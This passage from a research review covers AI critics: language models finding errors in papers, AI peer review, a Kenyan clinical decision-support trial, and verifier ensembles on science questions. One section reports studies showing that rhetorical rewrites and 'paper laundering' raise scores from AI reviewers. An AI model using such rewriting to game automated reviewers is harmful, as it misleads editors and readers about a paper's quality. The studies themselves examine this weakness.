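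| Test | Errors | Best single result | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 acknowledged by authors | 21.1% (o3) | 37.8% (four runs of o3) |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted in machine-learning papers | 60.0% (GPT-5) | not reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | planted in 24 papers from eight fields | 71.6% (GPT-5.5) | 83.3% (six models) |
| Litvak | 100 planted in psychology papers | 71% (GPT-5.5) | 93% (all systems) |

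### Pooling critics, and the errors that none of them found

The last column of the table counts an error as found if any of the pooled critics found it. Nguyen and colleagues gained almost 12 percentage points of recall by combining six models, and Litvak gained 22. He describes ensembling as very effective, and these results clearly support that for recall.

The gain is still far smaller than it would be if critics missed errors independently. In that case, the share of errors that all six of Nguyen and colleagues' models missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

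0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.007

That is under 1%, but the models together missed 16.7%. By the same calculation, practically no error should escape all eleven systems in Litvak's results, but seven did. The systems differ enough to make using a second one worthwhile, but they miss many of the same errors.

It is less clear whether running one model repeatedly helps. Four runs of o3 found about twice as many of the SPOT errors as a single run. Litvak ran the same models three times and found nothing new, although he notes that he didn't vary the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

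Each additional critic or run also adds false alarms. Litvak's eleven systems produced 3,641 findings, more than 360 per paper, counting duplicates. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that lists ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. After ten runs, someone would have to sift through about 100 issues to find one that matters.

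All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (registering a study's plan in advance) and the sentence confirming that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful human reviewer would have asked about the missing statements, but he did not test any human reviewers.

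The judges of clinical notes in Fox and colleagues' study had the same weakness, and a list of facts from the consultation helped them. A paper comes with no transcript of the research, so the list would need another source, perhaps a reporting checklist for the type of study. A checklist might have caught the missing preregistration statement, but it is less likely to catch a missing detail specific to one experiment. Neither Bianchi and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues included omissions among their planted errors, so their recall figures leave out what may be the hardest kind to catch.

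### How authors rated Google's tool

Jayaram and colleagues built the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) at Google. It divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones, checks the resulting reports with Google search, and combines them. Google offered authors one free PAT review of their manuscript before the 2026 submission deadlines of two computer-science conferences, STOC and ICML. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey.

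| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Over 90% of these authors found the feedback helpful, yet more than a third did not call it mostly factual. An author who gets one real bug and several mistaken complaints may well be grateful, so ratings of the feedback's helpfulness don't measure its precision. One STOC author, Vijay Vazirani, reported that PAT had found a fatal bug in his algorithm in time for him to fix it. The survey received responses for at most about one in five of the reviewed submissions, and authors with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

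A smaller study found a similar gap. In *PaperDoctor*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 25 graduate students feedback on 30 of their unfinished papers. All 30 overall ratings were positive, but the students accepted only 70.6% of the 1,299 feedback items as real issues.

Jayaram and colleagues report one direct test of accuracy, on the 26 mathematics and computer-science papers in SPOT that contain errors in equations or proofs. PAT found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), and a single call to the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). One of the researchers checked every decision by the automatic grader. The comparison is good evidence that PAT's extra computation helps with mathematical errors, but it measures only recall, and the version that authors used at the conferences ran on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The errors were also public by then, so some may have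 appeared in the model's training data or search results.

The improvement since SPOT's release is harder to measure. Jayaram and colleagues list o3's 21.1% alongside their own results but warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because their own grader was more lenient. The 21.1% also covers every type of error, including duplicated images, and o3 found none of those. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% over four pooled runs.

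### From finding errors to judging papers

A model that can find most of the errors in a paper may seem nearly ready to decide whether the paper deserves publication, and some reviewers apparently already let models make that decision. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram, a company that detects machine-written text, that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated, against the conference's rules.

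The presence of errors doesn't separate good papers from bad ones. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers that had passed peer review, so rejecting every paper with a flagged mistake would have left 19 to publish.

Counting the comments works better. Nguyen and colleagues compared highly regarded papers with poorly regarded ones, as measured by citations, review scores, conference decisions and a combination of the three. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. That is impressive for a system that wasn't asked to rate papers, but the groups came from the extremes. One comparison, for example, used the 30 papers with the best review scores and the 30 with the worst. The figure dropped to 66% when papers that a conference had selected for an award or a talk were compared with papers it had rejected, and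 the confidence interval of 40% to 89% includes the 50% expected from guessing. The papers also dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models could have learned in training which ones became famous.

A list of errors leaves out much of what human reviewers care about. Nguyen and colleagues compared comments from AI systems and human reviewers on the same papers, grouped by subject. Humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on whether the idea was new. Being free of errors doesn't make a paper worth publishing, and important ideas can appear in flawed papers.

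The two models in Alharbi's study gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10. Human reviewers had given one of those groups, the clear rejections, an average of 3.4. When Alharbi supplied the figures along with the text, the models gave higher scores and found fewer errors. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

Newer models do better as judges. In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models score 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. Given one paper from each half, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time. Human decisions are too noisy for any critic to match perfectly. When the NeurIPS conference sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with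 the 35% expected from random decisions. Claude's scores therefore carry information about quality, but a single score would be a poor basis for rejecting a paper.

### Scores that move with the wording

Vasu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model's score depends on how confidently a paper is written. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each paper, with instructions to leave the evidence, scope and meaning of every claim unchanged. All six reviewing models scored the confident version higher more often than they scored it lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, scoring the confident version higher for 40% of papers and lower for 6%. It would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. For GPT-5.5, these acceptance figures were 5.6% and 1.0%.

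The hedged versions contained an unusually high 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. So the models mostly lowered scores for hedging, and an author who already writes in the ordinary style of the field has less to gain from sounding more confident than the headline comparison suggests. Heavy hedging arguably also changes the content, since a reader may reasonably take it as a sign that the researchers doubt their results. Differences between native and non-native English had no significant effect on the scores.

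Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested which changes in presentation affect AI reviewers' scores. They made 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR submissions and had five models review them. On average, emphasising a paper's favourable comparisons raised its overall score by 0.29 points, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised the score by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. More sophisticated vocabulary and sentence structure made almost no difference. Telling the models to be strict lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make them less sensitive to the rewriting.

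The same kind of rewrite could raise a paper's score with one reviewing model and lower it with another. Combining all the favourable changes raised scores when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but hardly raised them when GPT-5.5 did it. Li and colleagues conclude that rhetoric is not a universal way to fool AI reviewers. The rewriting models could also reorganise the text and rework captions and tables, so part of the gain may reflect clearer explanation, which a reviewer can legitimately reward.

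Authors can benefit from this without knowing about it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which a model rewrites a paper once, automatically, to get a better review. In a test with 60 ICLR papers, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores from each reviewer rose more often than they fell.

Human reviewers respond to style as well, and polished writing used to be a reasonable hint of careful work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that this has changed. More complex writing was associated with greater success in peer review among papers written without a language model, but with less success among papers written with one. Li and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers mostly ignore this signal and respond instead to how forcefully a paper presents its evidence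 and novelty, which a rewriting model can change just as easily.

### A list for authors and a verdict for editors

Bianchi and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues, want models to help authors find problems, not to judge papers. An error list can be useful even if it is less reliable than a verdict would need to be. The 316 flags in Bianchi and colleagues' sample average about five per paper, of which roughly one was false. The author, who knows the paper best, can check five flags in an afternoon. If the checker misses an error, the paper is no worse than before. A verdict gives the author nothing specific to check, and a wrong one can keep their paper from being published.

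An author gains nothing by fooling a tool that checks their own draft, so the tool's accuracy in a static test should be a fair guide to its accuracy in use. But when a critic's score decides who gets published, authors have a reason to rewrite their papers until the score goes up.

This is a strong argument for tools like PAT, provided that the list of flags is short and mostly right. Five flags are manageable, but GPT-5.5 produced more than 50 per paper in Litvak's test. In a public trial of OpenAIReview, users voted on only 690 of 27,587 comments, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. A model that sorted the negative votes attributed 109 to false alarms and 63 to correct comments that the author had rejected. Authors can be wrong about their own papers, which is also a reason not to treat the 70.6% acceptance rate among Lin and colleagues' students as a measure of precision.

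Comparing AI comments with those of human reviewers doesn't establish whether the AI comments are correct. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) makes this comparison for 20 computer-architecture papers and treats the human comments as the ground truth. A correct AI complaint that no human made therefore earns no credit, and a mistaken one that a human shared counts as a success.

Jayaram and colleagues also worry that authors who use these tools to fix obvious problems may make their papers "look superficially stronger", so that reviewers have to work harder to tell which ones are sound. A sloppy equation is a warning to check the rest of the proof, and correcting it removes that warning. The remaining errors are the ones the author's tool couldn't find, so a reviewer who runs the same tool will probably miss them too.

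A reviewer who uses several different critics has a better chance of finding errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the other five models together found about 41% of the errors that GPT-5.5 had missed. In Litvak's test, the other systems found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one had missed. The remaining seven were the omissions. An author who corrected the other 93 errors would have a paper that looked more careful but still gave no sign of what was missing.

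## Primary care: a model that checks clinicians' decisions

A clinician has only a few minutes to consider a critic's feedback, with the patient in the room, while an author can spend an afternoon checking a list of possible errors in a paper. In Kenya, *clinical officers* provide most primary care. They train for three years, spend a supervised year as interns, and then often work without a senior colleague to consult. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a critic called AI Consult to check its clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of it in ordinary visits. OpenAI made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

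### How AI Consult works

AI Consult reads only what the clinical officer types into the patient's electronic record. Whenever the officer finishes one of five fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications), the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt also includes a summary of clinical guidelines, details of how Penda works, and examples of each grade of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

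- **Green** appears as a tick and means the model found no concern.
- **Yellow** appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red** opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

Even after a red alert, the officer can leave the decision as it is. If they change the record, the model checks it again.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a useful yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but the alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert led to a check she could do on the spot, although the model hadn't diagnosed the defect.

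Penda learned from earlier versions when to show the advice. In one version, clinicians had to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

Penda also had to adjust the alert thresholds because, as with OpenAI's code reviewer, a correct alert was not always worth the interruption. In early tests, the model raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. These alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required staff to change how they recorded histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, because later decisions depend on them. It also stopped the model from recommending tests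 that the clinics couldn't do.

### Errors with and without the critic

Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to have access to AI Consult. The study covered nearly 40,000 patient visits between late January and mid-April 2025, handled by 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. The software also ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

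A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult, or that the study was about an AI tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results come from the seven weeks after a one-month induction period.

| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month (95% interval) | Relative reduction, main period (95% interval) |
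|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Combined with the relative reductions, these figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. This is an improvement, but most of the errors remained.

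Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a real benefit rather than create a false one.

A bigger worry is that the panel rated notes rather than the visits themselves. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. A clinician who asked a patient the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would seem to have taken a better history. This may explain some of the large improvement in history-taking, but it is a less natural explanation for the drop in inappropriate prescriptions, which the panel also found.

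Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors and o3's showed 19.1%, both well above the 12.7% from the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest the gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians with AI Consult had revised their records in response to one OpenAI model, so another might well rate those records too highly.

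### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and thought they were generally good, but clinicians often didn't see them or didn't act on them.

Some of the reasons were mundane. The system had slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached staff to write notes during the visit. Clinicians who used the tool well told their colleagues how it had helped them. Penda also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers.

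The rate among clinicians with access then fell to 20%, while the rate in the other group stayed around 40%. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors also grew, although the intervals for the two periods overlap. Penda was still improving the prompts and the software during the first month, so coaching can't be credited with all of the improvement. Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

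A static test of the model's alerts would have shown little of this, because it would not have measured whether anyone acted on them. Measuring only the clinician and the model together has the opposite problem, because a lack of improvement doesn't show that the model's advice was poor. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

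The left-in-red rate is not a measure of accuracy either, since it only records whether the model still objects. A clinician can lower it by giving better care or by writing a note that the model likes better. The physicians' ratings are a better test of the alerts. The table shows how often they found an error, according to the last colour AI Consult gave:

| Last colour | History errors | Investigation errors | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
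|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but apparently not about whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. Even when treatment ended on green, the physicians found a treatment error in a third of visits.

These rates also give a rough estimate of Youden's index (J) for diagnosis. The widths of the published intervals imply about 310 red, 1,400 yellow and 1,240 green verdicts. Red verdicts alone would have flagged 16% of the wrong diagnoses and 8% of the right ones, so J is about 0.08. Red and yellow verdicts together would have flagged 72% and 52%, so J is about 0.2. Both estimates are probably too low, because they leave out every error that a clinician corrected after an alert and because the physicians'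 disagreements pull J towards zero.

### Whether patients did better

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for treatment (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

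Penda's safety reports include two deaths, one in each group. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who had no access to AI Consult, which was running silently and had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. The other patient was an infant with a low oxygen level. AI Consult repeatedly recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. The reports contain no case where AI Consult's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of these, a woman in her first trimester received a drug she should not have taken.

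A mostly different team followed up with a randomised trial designed around patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Independent physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

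Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups had different mixes of clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. WEMU reports the adjusted figure as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which readers could easily take to mean that the AI group had fewer failures.

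The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller reduction. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told reporters that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians again preferred the records of clinicians with AI Consult. With AI Consult, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). But the trial found no clear improvement in specific practices such as antibiotic prescribing for fever or the treatment of high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

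The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The 91.8% isn't exactly the share of alerts that caught a real mistake, because advice to repeat a measurement can be appropriate even if the clinician made no mistake. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly, and 23.2% not at all. The panel judged their decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike Penda's earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so poor uptake may have hidden some of its potential benefit.

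### Judging the notes or the patient

Both Nairobi studies found clearer improvements in the records than in the patients. The trial may have been too small, but a study in Nigeria supports a less favourable explanation. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two outpatient clinics draft a care plan for each patient and then revise it, if they wished, after a model commented on it. On-site physicians examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which.

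The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes rated the revised plans more highly. But Abaluck and colleagues report that the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. It didn't significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions that the clinics detected.

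A reviewer who sees only the notes has much the same information as the model, and can miss whatever the health worker failed to notice or write down. The on-site physicians could make mistakes too, but they had examined the patient. The Nigerian result makes the physicians' ratings of Penda's records weaker evidence of better care, but it comes from two clinics with their own tool, so it doesn't show that the improvements in Nairobi weren't real.

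### When the model is wrong

A false alarm wastes a clinician's time and, if the clinician believes it, can also lead them to change a correct decision. Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated advice too readily *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

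Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). If the harm occurred only in the three flawed cases, the differences on those cases were about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians offered the flawed advice may never have seen the errors.

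The comparison group received correct advice, and no group worked without the model, so some of the difference may reflect the first group missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The trial also tested a model that proposes diagnoses, whereas AI Consult comments on a decision the clinician has already recorded. This may make its mistakes easier to resist, and clinicians in Nairobi did often ignore it.

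Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

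A second critic may reduce the harm. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a traffic light based on the average accuracy rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both, the trial can't separate the effect of the three critics from that of the benchmark result, which was a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

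Those three critics checked another model's advice, whereas AI Consult checked clinicians' decisions. Clinicians make mistakes for reasons such as haste and gaps in knowledge, and nobody had trained them to get GPT-4o's approval, although Penda's rankings gave them some reason to seek it. Researchers had inserted the errors in ChatGPT's advice to test the physicians, so those errors weren't shaped to pass a critic either. Neither kind of error shows how well a medical critic would check a model that had learned which mistakes the critic accepts.

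## Expert science questions: using a verifier to choose among answers

The physicians who rated the Nairobi records often disagreed about what counted as an error. Exam questions avoid this problem because each has an agreed answer. Researchers can have a critic judge answers without seeing the key, then use the key to measure how often the critic was right.

Much of the recent work uses two question sets, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard for non-experts even with web access. HLE covers more fields and is harder. A program can compare a chosen option with the answer key, but no formal checker can confirm an argument about, say, a reaction mechanism. A verifier without the key has to judge the argument on its merits, as it would if nobody knew the answer.

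A system can use the verifier's verdicts in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes n answers to a question and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. In *selective answering*, the system gives an answer only if the verifier accepts it, and otherwise passes the question to a person or a stronger model. Evaluating selective answering requires measuring both the accuracy of the answers given and the *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers.

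### Why drawing more answers can hurt

The more answers a model writes to a question, the more likely it is that at least one is right, but the system still has to pick a right one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the *generation-verification gap* as the share of questions for which at least one generated answer is right, minus the share for which the system returns a right answer.

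More answers can widen this gap until the system does worse than with a single answer. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers to a question are right and the verifier scores them 0.8. Another 38% are wrong in ordinary ways and score 0.5. The last 2% are convincing errors that score 0.9. Best-of-n returns a right answer when the pool contains at least one right answer and no convincing error, which has probability

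0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ

| Answers drawn | Chance that the top-scored answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 81.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% |
| 8 | 85.0% |
| 16 | 72.4% |
| 64 | 27.4% |

In a static test with a threshold of 0.7, this verifier would accept every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, for an excellent Youden's index (J) of 0.95. But best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer in the pool, and a pool of 64 probably contains a convincing wrong answer.

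Two simple alternatives do better in this example. Picking at random among the answers that score above 0.7 gives a correct answer 96.8% of the time, however many answers the model writes. *Majority voting* ignores the verifier and returns the most common answer. With 64 answers, it would be right more than 90% of the time, even if all the wrong answers were the same. Majority voting fails on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, which are also the questions where a verifier could help most.

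Real scores overlap more than these, so accuracy may level off instead of collapsing. As n grows, accuracy depends on what share of the very highest-scoring answers are right. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy selection can reach is limited by how the verifier behaves at thresholds so strict that almost no wrong answers pass, and that this limit can't be predicted from tests with only a few samples.

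### Weighting many weak verifiers

If one verifier gives a bad answer a very high score, others may not. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver on this idea. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, answer each question many times, and scored the answers with 33 verifiers of similar or smaller size. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so weighting them by accuracy beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Learning those weights required a large set of answers already marked right or wrong.

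Weaver estimates the weights almost without such labels:

1. It converts every verifier's scores into votes for "right" or "wrong" and drops the verifiers that seem uninformative.
2. It estimates how accurate the remaining verifiers are from how often they agree with one another.
3. It combines the votes into a probability that each answer is right, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

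The second step may seem like magic, but it follows from an assumption that verifiers make their errors independently. If p is the share of answers that are right, then under this assumption two verifiers' votes satisfy

covariance of their votes = p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are their Youden indices. Three verifiers give three such equations, enough to solve for three unknown indices. Weaver does need p, which it estimates from a labelled sample of 1% of the questions.

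Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver improved on majority voting by 13.5% and, for 70B models, on a single answer by 14.5%. These figures are averages over GPQA Diamond and other reasoning and mathematics tasks, so the gain on science questions alone could differ. The team also trained a much smaller model to imitate Weaver's combined score, and this model kept nearly all of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

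A test with a stronger model found no such gain. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) drew eight answers to each GPQA Diamond question from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Majority voting was right on 83.3% of questions, while Sonnet was right on 81.8% when it read the eight answers and picked the most consistent one. The difference is only three questions, and Sonnet had to look for consistency rather than score each answer for correctness.

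### Nine judges, two votes

The weak point in Weaver's method is its assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently. If two verifiers make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy. In an extreme case, if half of the answers are right and a verifier accepts half of all the answers, the formula would rate that verifier and an exact copy of it as perfectly accurate, however bad they were.

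Gupta and Joshi's survey states that nine frontier judges amount to about two independent votes. The figure comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which did not use science questions. In its main test, each judge decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

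Kohli recorded which pairs each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. The average was 0.391. He then used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys, in which k is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The average of the nine judges' errors therefore varies as much as the average of 2.18 independent judges' errors would. More judges would add little, because the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

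All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

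Some of these "errors" are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the count rose only to 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on a task closer to a critic's work, choosing the better of two model answers. The count may not be exactly two votes on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation may be higher or lower, but the calculation is easy to repeat for any panel whose answers someone can mark.

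Kohli also gained almost nothing from weighting the judges by accuracy, which seems to conflict with Weaver's results. The results may differ because Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, while Weaver's verifiers ranged from good to useless. Weighting can reduce the influence of poor verifiers, but it can't recover a right answer that every verifier rejects.

### Stronger models leave errors that are harder to catch

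Zhou and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% when a stronger model wrote the answers. The questions were all mathematics, but Gupta and Joshi repeat the figures without saying so.

The trend also held for 1,196 college-level questions from 14 disciplines, including the humanities, and for 901 questions that require reasoning in ordinary language. The second group includes GPQA Diamond, so the trend probably applies to expert science questions. But GPQA Diamond makes up less than a quarter of that group, which also contains two sets of logic puzzles, so the drop on expert science questions could be larger or smaller. Further tests with reasoning models and with a much larger open model also showed the trend.

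Stronger models benefit less from a verifier because they make fewer errors and the verifier accepts a larger share of them. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer. If a weak model is right half the time and the verifier rejects 68% of its errors, 76% of the accepted answers are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the verifier rejects 17% of its errors, only 91.6% of the accepted answers are right.

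In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, using GPT-4o to filter answers to one set of mathematics problems cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For the strongest answering models, the gain from filtering never exceeded about 10 points. GPT-4o was also little better at verifying their answers than a 7-billion-parameter model.

Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. On hard questions in the group that includes GPQA Diamond, the verifiers' balanced accuracy was below 50%, so J was negative and the answers they approved were less likely to be right than the ones they rejected.

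One likely explanation is that Zhou and colleagues defined a hard question as one that the fifteen models in the study mostly got wrong. The models answered these questions correctly only 10% to 30% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options, so many of them probably chose the same wrong option. A verifier that solves the question itself and compares answers would tend to approve that option and reject the right one.

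### Making a model defend its answer

The verifiers described so far read an answer and give a verdict. Sedoc and colleagues let the verifier ask questions first, a method they call *prover-verifier deliberation*. Neither the prover nor the verifier receives special training for it.

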